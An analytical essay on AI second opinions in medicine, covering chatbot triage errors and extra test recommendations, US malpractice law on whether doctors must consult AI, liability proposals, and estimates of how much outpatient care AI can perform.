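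epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that the model's advice shifted strongly towards less urgent care when the case included a comment that minimized the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7. The reviewers noted that this effect was significant only in borderline cases. If a patient feels worse the day after seeing a doctor and asks ChatGPT for a second opinion, uploading the doctor's note that the symptoms are nothing to worry about could plausibly have the same effect.

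Newer models do better but still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on respiratory questions in which ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in four of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. The choice of chatbot clearly matters, but the improvement over earlier models is hard to measure because the cases differ from Mount Sinai's.

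A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in spotting these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated an emergency 23 times and reported high confidence each time, as they did in 95.6% of all their ratings.

### Extra tests and referrals

A second opinion can also do harm by recommending too much care. In a study published in *NEJM AI*, researchers at Stanford, the Technion in Israel and elsewhere gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from the notes of 200 real American outpatient and emergency visits. Each system wrote its own plan, and the researchers priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 a visit and the doctors' plans $97, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). The figure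 of 3.2 times the cost in Xi's *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (2026) comes from these averages.

Tests and referrals contributed about equally to the difference. The AI systems also recommended nearly twice as many new drugs as the doctors did, and the systems built for medicine didn't recommend less than general chatbots did. In the two thirds of visits where the doctor ordered no tests, every AI system recommended some, often a standard panel. Asking the systems to consider cost narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

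The study shows that these systems, on their own, recommend more care than doctors do, but it can't show how much of the extra care was wasteful. The researchers compared the AI plans with what the doctors did, which wasn't necessarily what they should have done, and some of the extra tests might have caught something the doctors missed. The study also didn't follow patients to see whether tests helped or harmed them. The doctors had also examined the patients, and may have ruled out problems that someone reading only the notes would want to test for.

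Still, if a chatbot recommends blood tests to nearly everyone whose doctor ordered none, its recommendation to a particular patient is little evidence that the doctor made a mistake. Following the recommendation may also lead to a borderline result, another test, and weeks of worry. Dvir Aran, the study's lead author, calls the systems' output "suggestions, not plans of care".

Microsoft's MAI-DxO shows that a budget and a built-in check on low-value tests can curb AI's tendency to order too many, but the ordinary chatbots patients use have neither.

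### What a disagreement means

An invented example shows how a patient should treat a chatbot that disagrees with the doctor. Suppose doctors make 1,000 diagnoses and get 100 wrong. Suppose also that AI disputes 80 of the wrong diagnoses and 90 of the 900 correct ones.

| | AI disputes it | AI agrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor is wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Doctor is right | 90 | 810 | 900 |
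| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The AI flags 170 of the doctors' diagnoses as wrong, and 80 of those (47%) are wrong. It catches four fifths of the doctors' mistakes and wrongly flags only a tenth of their correct diagnoses, but slightly more than half of its flags are mistaken because there are nine times as many correct diagnoses as incorrect ones.

When an AI disagrees with the doctor, the chance that the doctor's diagnosis is wrong rises from 10% to 47%. That is reason enough to look into the diagnosis, but not a strong enough reason to stop taking a prescribed drug. Even when the doctor is wrong, the AI's alternative may be wrong as well. The patient can ask the doctor which findings support the original diagnosis and which test would distinguish it from the AI's. If the doctor has no good answer, the patient can take the question to a specialist.

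How much checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If the chatbot suspects a heart attack where the doctor diagnosed indigestion, a 47% chance is far more than enough to justify going to hospital immediately. If it suggests a different cause for a mild rash, waiting a week may be reasonable.

The result also depends on how likely the doctor was to be wrong. If only 2% of diagnoses are wrong, as might be the case for a simple complaint, 14% of the same AI's objections are justified. If 30% are wrong, perhaps because the patients have already had a treatment that failed, 77% of its objections are justified. A second opinion from AI is therefore most useful to people who already have a reason to doubt the doctor's diagnosis.

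The AI's agreement is reassuring in this example, since only 20 of the 830 undisputed diagnoses, or 2.4%, are wrong. But if the AI had read the doctor's conclusions, it might dispute half as many diagnoses of each kind, 40 wrong ones and 45 right ones. Its objections would still be justified 47% of the time, but 60 of the 915 undisputed diagnoses, or 6.6%, would be wrong. The AI's agreement would then be much less reassuring, though the patient would see no difference in its answers.

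If a doctor spends ten minutes checking each of these disagreements, 170 of them take about 28 hours, or 21 minutes for each wrong diagnosis. That is worthwhile if the doctor recognizes the mistakes and they are serious. In *Artificial intelligence disrupts health care delivery*, Smith (2026), an internist at an Amazon clinic in Silicon Valley, estimates that about half of his primary care visits already involve a patient who has consulted ChatGPT and brought an answer he has to debate.

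### What patients gain

The strongest case for a chatbot is that many of its users would otherwise get no second opinion, so comparing it with a specialist is irrelevant for them. Another doctor may cost money and take weeks to see, while a chatbot answers immediately, at any hour, and for as long as the patient has questions. Shortly before launching ChatGPT Health, OpenAI said that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, ask a health question every week, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*.

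Some patients have used AI to get a diagnosis that their doctors missed. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper report of a child whose chronic pain 17 doctors had failed to explain before ChatGPT identified the cause, and they say such accounts are now common. These accounts don't show how often this happens, because people rarely tell a newspaper when a chatbot wrongly suggests a rare disease. In the invented example, 80 patients would have a success to report and 90 would have had a false alarm.

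Chatbots carry less risk when patients use them to understand what the doctor said and to prepare for the next visit. A patient could upload a discharge summary, ask for an explanation in plain language, and take questions to the next appointment. If the chatbot's explanation is wrong, the doctor has a chance to correct it before anyone acts on it. Wachter told Perrone that he agrees with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health, but he expects it mostly to reinforce what medical professionals recommend rather than the contrarian views Kennedy often favours.

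## Whether it is malpractice not to consult AI

Kennedy was recommending AI to patients, but the remark he attributed to Altman and Millon's own remark are both about doctors. Both mean that a doctor who treats a patient without consulting AI commits malpractice. This is not true under American law in 2026. The investor Reid Hoffman had earlier made a more cautious claim, that failing to get a second opinion from AI could one day be malpractice. *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did*, an opinion piece in American Bazaar, interprets Hoffman's claim as a description of where expectations are heading, not of what the law requires.

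### What a patient has to prove

A patient who sues for malpractice must show that four things are more likely true than not:

1. Duty: the doctor owed the patient care, as any doctor who has agreed to treat someone does.
2. Breach: the doctor's care fell below the standard of care.
3. Causation: proper care would have prevented the injury.
4. Injury: the patient suffered harm that a court can compensate.

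The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same or a similar specialty would do in similar circumstances (Physicians Practice, 2026). Jurors don't know what a competent cardiologist does, so each side calls doctors as expert witnesses. Courts don't require expert testimony for mistakes that anyone can recognize, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient. A bad outcome doesn't prove a breach, and neither does the fact that a better doctor would have done something else.

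In a hypothetical case, a 45-year-old woman tells her family doctor that she has been tired for months, has lost weight and feels dizzy when she stands up. Routine blood tests show little, and the doctor diagnoses depression. Four months later she collapses. She has Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, which make hormones that help maintain blood pressure. Her lawyer types her original symptoms into a chatbot, which lists Addison's disease as the third possible diagnosis, and she sues the doctor for not consulting AI.

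The patient can easily show duty and injury. If competent family doctors would have suspected Addison's disease from those complaints, the doctor was negligent regardless of AI, and the chatbot adds little to her claim. If they would not have suspected it, she needs an expert to testify that competent family doctors check AI in such cases. The defence can reply that most don't, since the AMA's survey figures suggest only about one physician in seven uses AI to help with diagnosis.

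A patient who sues would also have difficulty proving causation. She has to show that AI would have named the disease from what the doctor knew at the time, and that the doctor would have acted on it. Her lawyer's own test of the AI may not show this, because the lawyer knew the diagnosis when choosing which symptoms to type in. The model may also have changed since, and may not answer the same question the same way twice. If AI would have named the disease 60% of the time, and the doctor would have ordered the right test in three quarters of those cases, the chance that consulting AI would have led to the diagnosis is 45%. Courts normally require more than 50%, though some states let patients recover damages for losing a chance of a better outcome.

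Altman's claim therefore matters legally only for mistakes that a competent doctor would make without AI. There could be many of these, since generalists miss most of the hard cases that AI gets right.

No patient is known to have won a malpractice claim over a doctor's failure to consult AI. Deepika Srivastava, the chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that there had been no documented American malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. According to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), the company is the country's largest physician-owned malpractice insurer, and its chief executive, Richard Anderson, had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits by June 2026. An insurer of that size would probably notice a trend, but malpractice claims often take years, so the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence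 of how courts will judge care given in 2026. The Doctors Company's *Will Courts Hold Physicians Accountable for AI Decisions?* says that early cases still rely on traditional malpractice principles.

### How a new tool becomes part of the standard

A tool becomes part of the standard of care as doctors adopt it and professional societies recommend it, without any agency announcing the change. Eventually an expert can credibly tell a jury that competent doctors don't work without it. The *American Bazaar* writer says that medicine normally requires proof that a tool improves care before doctors adopt it, and that it becomes standard practice only after adoption. The writer complains that doctors are now expected to use AI before that proof exists.

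Medicine has not always followed that order. The pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, spread through operating rooms in the 1980s. The American Society of Anesthesiologists encouraged its use in 1986 and made it part of its basic monitoring standards from 1990. In 1993, a Danish-led randomized trial of 20,802 patients found that anaesthetists with oximeters detected far more cases of low oxygen, but it did not find fewer complications or deaths. By then, a doctor who gave an anaesthetic without one would have been very hard to defend. AI checks could therefore become part of the standard of care without proof that they improve patients' health, as opposed to reducing doctors' errors.

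But "AI" is much less specific than "a pulse oximeter". The Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, according to Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026), and doctors use many others. Richard Anderson says in the same interview that physicians have essentially no ability to buy them thoughtfully. A doctor who consulted a poor chatbot would satisfy Altman's rule as he worded it. A workable legal standard would have to name a task and the kind of tool that competent doctors use for it, such as software that checks mammograms for tumours.

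### When following the profession is not enough

Altman's defenders could argue that doctors are wrong not to consult AI, even if most of them don't. American courts have occasionally accepted this kind of argument.

The classic case is a shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the captains missed the weather warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeals judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

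Washington State's supreme court applied the same reasoning to doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling's ophthalmologists treated her for years, mostly for what they thought was irritation from contact lenses, before they tested her eye pressure and found glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had permanently lost much of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that age has glaucoma. The court still found the doctors negligent as a matter of law, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

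A quick AI check has much the same appeal, since it costs very little and an illness it catches may be fatal.

Courts in other states have seldom followed *Helling*, for reasons that also apply to AI. Judges and jurors can assess the value of a radio on a tug more easily than the effects of a medical test. The Washington court considered the price of the test and the patient's loss of sight, but largely ignored false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, and one person in 25,000 is ill, it produces about 1,250 false alarms for every true case. Measuring pressure or asking a chatbot a question may cost almost nothing, but the follow-up is expensive. AI's tendency to recommend extra tests and referrals would add to that expense.

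Courts also tend to assume that doctors' customs reflect patients' interests, whereas a tug owner saves money by leaving out the radio. This assumption is sometimes too generous, since doctors also have habits and financial incentives. Predictability is a better argument for deferring to custom, because a doctor can find out what colleagues do but can't know what a court will later decide they all should have done. Washington's legislature responded to *Helling* in 1975 with a law that tied negligence to the skill of others in the profession, but the state's supreme court later held that the ruling had survived.

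Deference to custom has weakened somewhat since then. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, approved a new restatement of malpractice law. Courts that follow it would still judge doctors by what the profession regards as competent, but would have more room to find a common practice unreasonable when the evidence is against it. A patient could use this to argue that a doctor should have consulted AI even though most doctors don't yet. The patient would need strong evidence for using a particular tool for a particular task, and would be asking the court to go further than most have.

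### Following or rejecting unusual advice

A doctor who consults AI faces a different legal problem if it recommends something other than usual care.

| | Patient does well | Patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the AI | No injury, so no claim | Strongest claim, because the doctor departed from usual care |
| Doctor rejects the AI and gives usual care | No injury, so no claim | Weak claim, though the AI's advice may be used against the doctor |

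The law professor W. Nicholson Price and colleagues concluded in *JAMA* in 2019 that the law encouraged doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do. Their advice included learning when an algorithm applies and how much to trust it, according to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*.

Richard Anderson described the same asymmetry on a podcast in February 2026. If a doctor follows AI advice that differs from the standard of care and the patient does badly, he said, then "by definition, the doctor has violated the standard of care". If the patient does well, nobody sues, so following unusual advice exposes a doctor to liability without any legal benefit. Littrell reports that Anderson expects this to slow the adoption of AI.

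"By definition" is slightly too strong if the advice is merely unusual. Other experts may testify that following it was reasonable, and the patient still has to show that usual care would have prevented the harm. But Anderson is right about the incentive. If usual care harms ten patients in 100 and the AI's unusual recommendation would harm five, a doctor who follows the AI halves the harm, but the five injured patients can point to a departure from usual care. Most of the ten injured under usual care would have a weak case.

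When AI catches an ordinary mistake, such as a prescription for a drug to which the patient is allergic, following its warning returns the doctor to usual care and is both medically and legally safe. The law discourages doctors from acting on AI mainly when its advice is better than the profession's current practice, and the most ambitious claims for AI are about those cases.

Following AI's advice is not in itself a defence. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* says that malpractice law treats the physician as the final decision-maker whatever the algorithm recommended, and that relying on it without independent judgement may increase liability. Srivastava told Medical Economics that not using AI "could be seen as negligent", while relying on it too heavily may be careless. Srivastava's company insures doctors against both kinds of claim.

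Anderson still predicts that "AI will become the standard of care" eventually, though at different times in different venues and health systems. This seems likely. A radiologist in a hospital that runs AI on every scan may have to justify ignoring it years before a rural family doctor has to justify not having it. Once most doctors in a specialty follow AI on some task, rejecting its advice becomes the departure from usual care, and the bottom row of the table becomes the legally risky one. The asymmetry delays that change because the standard depends on what doctors do, and doctors have a legal reason not to be the first to follow AI.

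### How mock jurors judge doctors

A 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer suggests that Anderson's asymmetry is weaker in front of a jury than in the table. The experiment had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor less harshly for following the advice than for rejecting it. When AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor from blame.

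A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, comes closer to Altman's claim. Participants judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

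The differences between the first two rows could be due to chance, so participants did not clearly treat working without AI as a fault. They were much harsher on radiologists who missed a problem the AI had found. In the brain bleed case, telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms cut the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, but it made little difference in the cancer case.

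These results give doctors a legal reason not to consult AI, because a radiologist who never consults it can't have ignored its answer. However, the experiment did not include a radiologist who had a good AI system available and chose not to use it, and jurors might well judge that more harshly than not having one. The participants also heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate.

How the radiologist uses the AI may also matter. Bernstein and Sheppard told AJMC (2026) about a later experiment on "double reads", in which a radiologist examines the scan unaided and then again with the AI's result. Their results suggest that double reads could reduce perceived liability, and they stressed transparency and careful documentation. A record of the first reading shows that the radiologist exercised independent judgement. However, reading the scan twice takes longer, and AI is partly meant to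 save time.

### Who should answer for AI's mistakes

In the AMA's 2026 survey, doctors who consult AI named clear rules on who is liable for its errors as a top regulatory priority. Health care providers in most states remain liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI (not the insurance executive). *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him describing a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI that acts more independently.

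The AMA released its framework for liability in clinical AI on October 29, 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarizes the AMA's argument: doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. According to Tanner, the guiding principle is that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm.

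The framework also targets indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In these clauses, one party agrees to cover another's legal losses. A hospital that signs one in an AI vendor's favour may end up paying for a defect in the vendor's product.

In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a product that causes harm, the AMA wants that organization to be responsible. This builds on its 2023 statement that it would seek to limit physicians' liability for using AI.

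The case for shifting some liability from doctors to AI developers is strong when a doctor can't detect the AI's mistake. In an AMA example that Bettelheim gives, AI uses incomplete laboratory results to make a plausible recommendation that the doctor may have no way of checking. The developer can test its software on thousands of records with missing results, which a doctor seeing one patient can't do.

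But the doctor is often best placed to prevent other mistakes. However good the software is, only someone who talks to the widower can discover that he isn't taking his pills. Broad protection from liability would weaken the doctor's incentive to ask. The scope of the AMA's proposed protection would depend largely on the words "as intended". If a product's instructions say that doctors must verify its recommendations, a doctor who approves them without looking hasn't used it as intended, and the protection might not apply.

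Such instructions can also protect the company. In a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If a state shielded doctors and left such agreements in force, an injured patient might have nobody to sue. Requiring companies to carry insurance wouldn't solve this unless the law also made them liable.

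Hospitals generally support making developers and vendors monitor how their systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. In Utah, which is considering shared liability, Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance while it tests AI-assisted prescription renewals. Brian Anderson thinks this may be a sign that more technology companies will accept some liability.

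Richard Anderson told Medical Economics that the legal system has established ways to sue doctors and hospitals but almost no precedent for holding AI accountable. A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on July 22, 2026 may provide some. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, alleges that months of advice from ChatGPT delayed his care for a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs, and nearly killed him. He is suing OpenAI and Altman for negligence and the unauthorized practice of medicine, among other claims, and wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health until it has an independent safety assessment, Medical Economics (2026) reports.

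If Millon is right that a doctor commits malpractice by omitting the kind of second opinion ChatGPT provides, it is harder for OpenAI to answer the allegation of unauthorized practice by arguing that ChatGPT isn't practising medicine.

### Whether a doctor ought to check AI anyway

The claim that doctors ought to consult AI is much easier to defend morally than legally, because the legal standard depends heavily on what other doctors do, while a doctor's moral duty depends more on what would help the patient. If consulting AI takes a minute and has a fair chance of catching a serious mistake, "my colleagues don't do it" is a poor reason to skip it. Hand's opinion about the tugs is persuasive for the same reason.

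The argument is strongest when the diagnosis is uncertain, a mistake would be serious and no specialist is available. The woman with Addison's disease had months of unexplained symptoms, and her doctor had little to lose by asking AI what else could cause them. The argument is weaker for a routine prescription the doctor has written hundreds of times, and weaker still if the doctor would have to paste a patient's record into a consumer chatbot without privacy protections. Planted errors misled trained physicians in Lahore, so doctors should form their own view before consulting AI, then look for evidence that would settle any disagreement.

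A reasonable duty would therefore require doctors to use a tested tool where it is likely to help, but not to check AI before every diagnosis and prescription, which Altman's remark implies they should do. Breaking this narrower duty can be wrong without being malpractice. A doctor who has a puzzling patient, a good tool available and a minute to spare should consult it, even though its answer may later come up in a lawsuit.

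## How much medical work AI can already do

Requiring doctors to consult AI would add a step to their work. Landi reported that the consultancy McKinsey & Company, in an estimate published the same week as Kennedy's speech, found that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care in the United States (care without admission to a hospital bed, such as office visits).

The estimate probably comes from *The AI-powered future of care*, an article in McKinsey's online collection *Insights on Healthcare*. According to the summary there, AI "won't replace clinicians" but can improve quality, increase access and reshape the workforce, payments and patient volumes.

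### A percentage of what

An estimate of how much outpatient care AI can do could count visits, tasks, clinicians' hours or money, and the answer depends heavily on which is counted. For example, a hypothetical clinic might have 100 visits a week that average 18 minutes each. One AI system handles the 20 simplest visits, which take ten minutes each, without a clinician. Another writes the notes for all 100 visits and saves the clinician four minutes per visit.

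| | AI handles the 20 simplest visits | AI writes the notes for all 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that need no clinician | 20% | 0% |
| Clinicians' time saved | 11% | 22% |

Someone could fairly describe either system as doing about a fifth of the clinic's work. With the first, 20 patients a week no longer see a clinician, while with the second every patient still does and may notice only that the clinician types less. Measuring the share by spending would give different answers again, because a large part of outpatient spending goes on scans, drugs and procedures, and simple visits tend to be cheap.

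The headline alone therefore doesn't justify converting the 16% to 22% into doctors' hours, let alone jobs. The figure also isn't a share of "medical work", because it excludes all inpatient care, including most major surgery and all intensive care.

### Can, may, does and replaces

Four quantities are easy to confuse here, and the renewal of a prescription for blood pressure pills illustrates all of them:

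- What AI could technically do. A language model can read the record of a patient whose blood pressure is stable, check for interactions with other drugs and draft the renewal.
- What AI may lawfully do. State laws generally reserve prescribing for licensed clinicians, so in most of the country one of them has to approve the draft. Utah's test of AI-assisted renewals is an exception.
- What AI does now. Even where the law allows it, a clinic has to buy the software, connect it to its records and persuade patients to use it.
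- Jobs lost. If all of this happens, the clinic saves a few minutes a patient. It cuts a job only if it can combine enough of those minutes and has no better use for them.

McKinsey's phrase "already can perform" refers to the first of these. Use is growing but is mostly of a different kind. In a McKinsey survey, the share of healthcare organizations that had implemented generative AI rose from 25% in late 2023 to 47% in 2024 and 50% by the end of 2025, according to Open Minds' *50% Of Health Care Organizations Have Implemented Generative AI Tools*. McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare* discusses risk and safety among the barriers to wider use.

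An organization can answer yes to such a survey even if it uses AI only to draft billing letters. The few American physicians who use AI to help with diagnosis still make the diagnosis themselves. In August 2026, Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first health system to use a new AI tool from the records company Epic for office visits (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). The tool pulls insights from the patient's record, but the doctor still sees the patient.

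### One post in five

If McKinsey's 16% to 22% refers to working time, it equals 6.4 to 8.8 hours of a 40-hour week. In a practice with five doctors, that adds up to 32 to 44 hours a week, or about one full-time post, but it doesn't follow that the practice could manage with four doctors.

A family doctor who sees 15 patients a day for 18 minutes each would save three or four minutes a visit, or 43 to 59 minutes a day. If the practice can shorten appointments by that much, the doctor can see two or three more patients. If it can't, because patients need just as long to undress, describe their symptoms and ask questions, the doctor finishes the day's paperwork earlier. The saved time is useful, but it doesn't eliminate anyone's job.

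Someone also has to check the AI's work. In the bowel disease study by Neuse and colleagues, clinicians correcting a language model's draft needed 38% of the time they took to do the job by hand. If checking takes the same share of time in general, five doctors together save only 20 to 27 hours a week, or half to two thirds of a full-time post. Checking could take more or less time than that, depending on the task. Approving a routine letter takes seconds, but checking a diagnosis properly may mean examining the patient, which is most of the work AI was supposed to save.

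The practice would also need to have too few patients to fill the time it saved. Much of American primary care has more patients than doctors have time to see, and a practice with a waiting list can keep five doctors and see more people.

### Judging what AI can do

Any estimate like McKinsey's has to divide care into tasks, decide which ones AI can do, and add them up. The second step is the weakest because the result depends on who decides and what standard they use. For example, in the Boston clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues, AI took real patients' histories, but only by text. A panel of engineers might count history-taking as something AI can do, while a panel of family doctors might count only the first draft of the history.

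The standard AI is held to matters just as much. AI might have to match an average doctor, match a good one, or only be better than no care. A system that renews prescriptions correctly for 98 patients in 100 meets some of these standards and fails others, and the widower who forgets his pills would be one of the two patients whose renewals it gets wrong.

His case also shows why tasks can be hard to separate from a visit. A renewal appointment gives the doctor a reason to ask how he has managed since his wife died. If AI takes over the renewal, perhaps no one will ask him. Other tasks can be separated with little loss, such as filling in insurance forms, sending normal test results or drafting referral letters. An estimate based mainly on these tasks would be more believable than one that included a large share of examinations and difficult conversations.

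McKinsey has a commercial interest in the result, since it advises hospitals, insurers and technology companies on reorganizing their work. *The real future of work in healthcare* promotes productivity gains of up to 40% in billing operations, based on the firm's own experience. A large estimate of what AI can do gives a hospital executive a reason to hire consultants, and the assurance that AI won't replace clinicians makes the project easier to announce to staff. The estimate could still be right, and McKinsey's consultants have probably seen more health systems try AI than most academics have. But given the firm's commercial interest, outsiders need to be able to check its method, particularly its judgements about individual tasks.

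### Other estimates and measurements

*The next medical provider*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Primary, examines clinicians' jobs by role and workflow and concludes that AI can directly affect about $425 billion of the $1.05 trillion that the United States spends on clinical labour. That 40% share is about twice McKinsey's, but Primary counts work that AI can affect, while McKinsey counts care that AI can perform. For example, an AI summary that a doctor reads before seeing a patient affects the doctor's work without replacing it. Primary also assumes that physicians remain accountable. It invests in start-ups, so it too gains if people believe its estimate.

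Figures from surveys of clinicians are smaller. Philips, a medical technology company, surveyed 2,011 healthcare professionals in ten countries between February and April 2026, according to Health Populi's *AI Is Expanding Healthcare Access, Enabling Clinician Wellbeing, and Preparing Proactive Patients* (2026). According to Aesop Academy's (2026) summary of the results, AI was saving clinicians an average of 16 working days a year, and half said it let them see about eight more patients a week.

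Sixteen days is about 7% of a working year, less than half of McKinsey's lower figure if McKinsey was measuring time. The two answers are roughly consistent, since 16 days a year is a little under three hours a week, and eight visits of 18 minutes take 2.4 hours. But clinicians who spend most of the saved time on extra patients have little of it left for rest or longer appointments. Philips sells AI products, and people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool has saved them.

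Time savings can be even smaller when researchers measure them directly. In 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles published a randomized trial of AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the note. They assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe cut time per note by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. For a physician who spends four minutes on each note and has 15 visits a day, that 9.5% saves just under six minutes a day. The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so fuller use would probably have saved more, and scribes have improved since. But the trial measured how much time doctors saved when a clinic gave them the software, which is what a practice manager needs to know.

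In 2023, the Harvard economist David Cutler and three McKinsey consultants estimated that AI could raise productivity enough to save 5% to 10% of American health spending within about five years, using technology that already existed. A Brookings (2025) review of AI in healthcare cites their estimate and points out obstacles to adoption, including patients' fear that their data could leak.

Most of that five-year period has passed, and there is little sign of the productivity gain. Patel and Singhal report in a November 2026 McKinsey article, *What to expect in US healthcare in 2027 and beyond*, that productivity in healthcare delivery fell by about 1% a year from 2019 to 2025, while it grew by 2% a year in the wider private economy. The healthcare figure is based on official data for private community hospitals, so it is weak evidence about doctors' offices, and the pandemic explains some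 of the fall. The data also end before 2026, when AI improved a great deal.

Patel and Singhal expect productivity gains and reorganization with new technology to raise providers' profit margins by at most one percentage point. Competition and insurers would take part of any saving, so the change in margins understates the effect of AI. Still, McKinsey evidently doesn't expect its clients to stop paying for a fifth of their outpatient care soon.

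### The argument from doctor shortages

The strongest practical argument for letting AI do more is that there aren't enough doctors. Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's investment firm, argues that medical expertise is so expensive that it is "hierarchically rationed and hard to access". *The Future of the Healthcare Workforce*, a report on using AI to assist clinicians, proposes responses to growing demand and a shrinking workforce that range from AI scribes and care coordination to support for clinical decisions.

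In primary care, though, the workforce as a whole isn't expected to shrink. The appendix to McKinsey Health Institute's *Primary care, reimagined*, a model built in collaboration with the West Health Institute, uses federal projections up to 2037 and extends them to 2050:

| | Visits a day | Number in 2025 | Number in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family physicians | 15 | 112,000 | 117,000 |
| General internists | 9 | 88,000 | 92,000 |
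| Geriatricians | 7 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Nurse practitioners in primary care | 13 | 76,000 | 152,000 |
| Physician assistants in primary care | 14 | 38,000 | 46,000 |

The total rises by 29%, but the number of doctors rises by only 5%, and nurse practitioners account for four fifths of the increase. So patients will see a doctor less often whatever happens with AI. For many of them, the realistic alternative to AI is a nurse practitioner or a long wait.

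Multiplying the 2025 numbers by the model's annual visits per clinician gives a capacity of about 1.05 billion visits a year. If McKinsey's 16% to 22% were a share of visits, and applied equally to primary care, AI could take on 170 to 230 million of them. Providing that many would take 43,000 to 59,000 family physicians.

The extra capacity could go to people who need care but aren't getting it. The model includes them in demand, which it calculates by adding the visits people make now to those that undiagnosed and untreated people would make if 90% of them received the usual care. Part of the shortage it measures therefore comes from people who aren't trying to get an appointment. AI that finds their illnesses would turn that need into actual visits.

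New treatments have the same effect. The model assumes that each patient who starts a weight-loss drug such as semaglutide needs three more primary care visits a year, for monitoring and dose changes. More than 100 million American adults, about 40%, are obese. If the share of them taking these drugs rose from 11% to 35%, the model's maximum, they would need about 75 million more visits a year. That alone would use up between a third and nearly half of the capacity AI might free. AI systems also tend to recommend more tests and referrals than doctors do, which would use up some of the rest.

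The McKinsey Health Institute says nobody has independently verified the model's analysis, and that it leaves out where clinicians choose to work and what patients prefer. A surplus of doctors in Boston does little for a rural county. AI could help there because patients can reach it from anywhere, but someone nearby still has to draw blood and listen to patients' chests.

A shortage of doctors is a good reason to use AI for people who would otherwise wait months or go without care. But it isn't evidence that AI is as good as a doctor, and it doesn't justify replacing a doctor the patient already has.

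### AI in primary care as a business

Companies are already investing on the assumption that patients will go to AI first. In November 2026 Oura, which makes smart rings that track heart rate and breathing, announced a $625 million deal to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *AI is coming for primary care* that the deal made predictions at HLTH, a healthcare conference in Las Vegas later that month, more credible. Some experts expect AI to let primary care doctors manage more patients, and others expect it to replace those doctors. One executive from a wearables company spoke of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors".

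The two predictions suit different businesses. A clinic that employs doctors gains if each doctor can treat more patients. A company that sells rings and has few doctors gains more if patients don't need a doctor.

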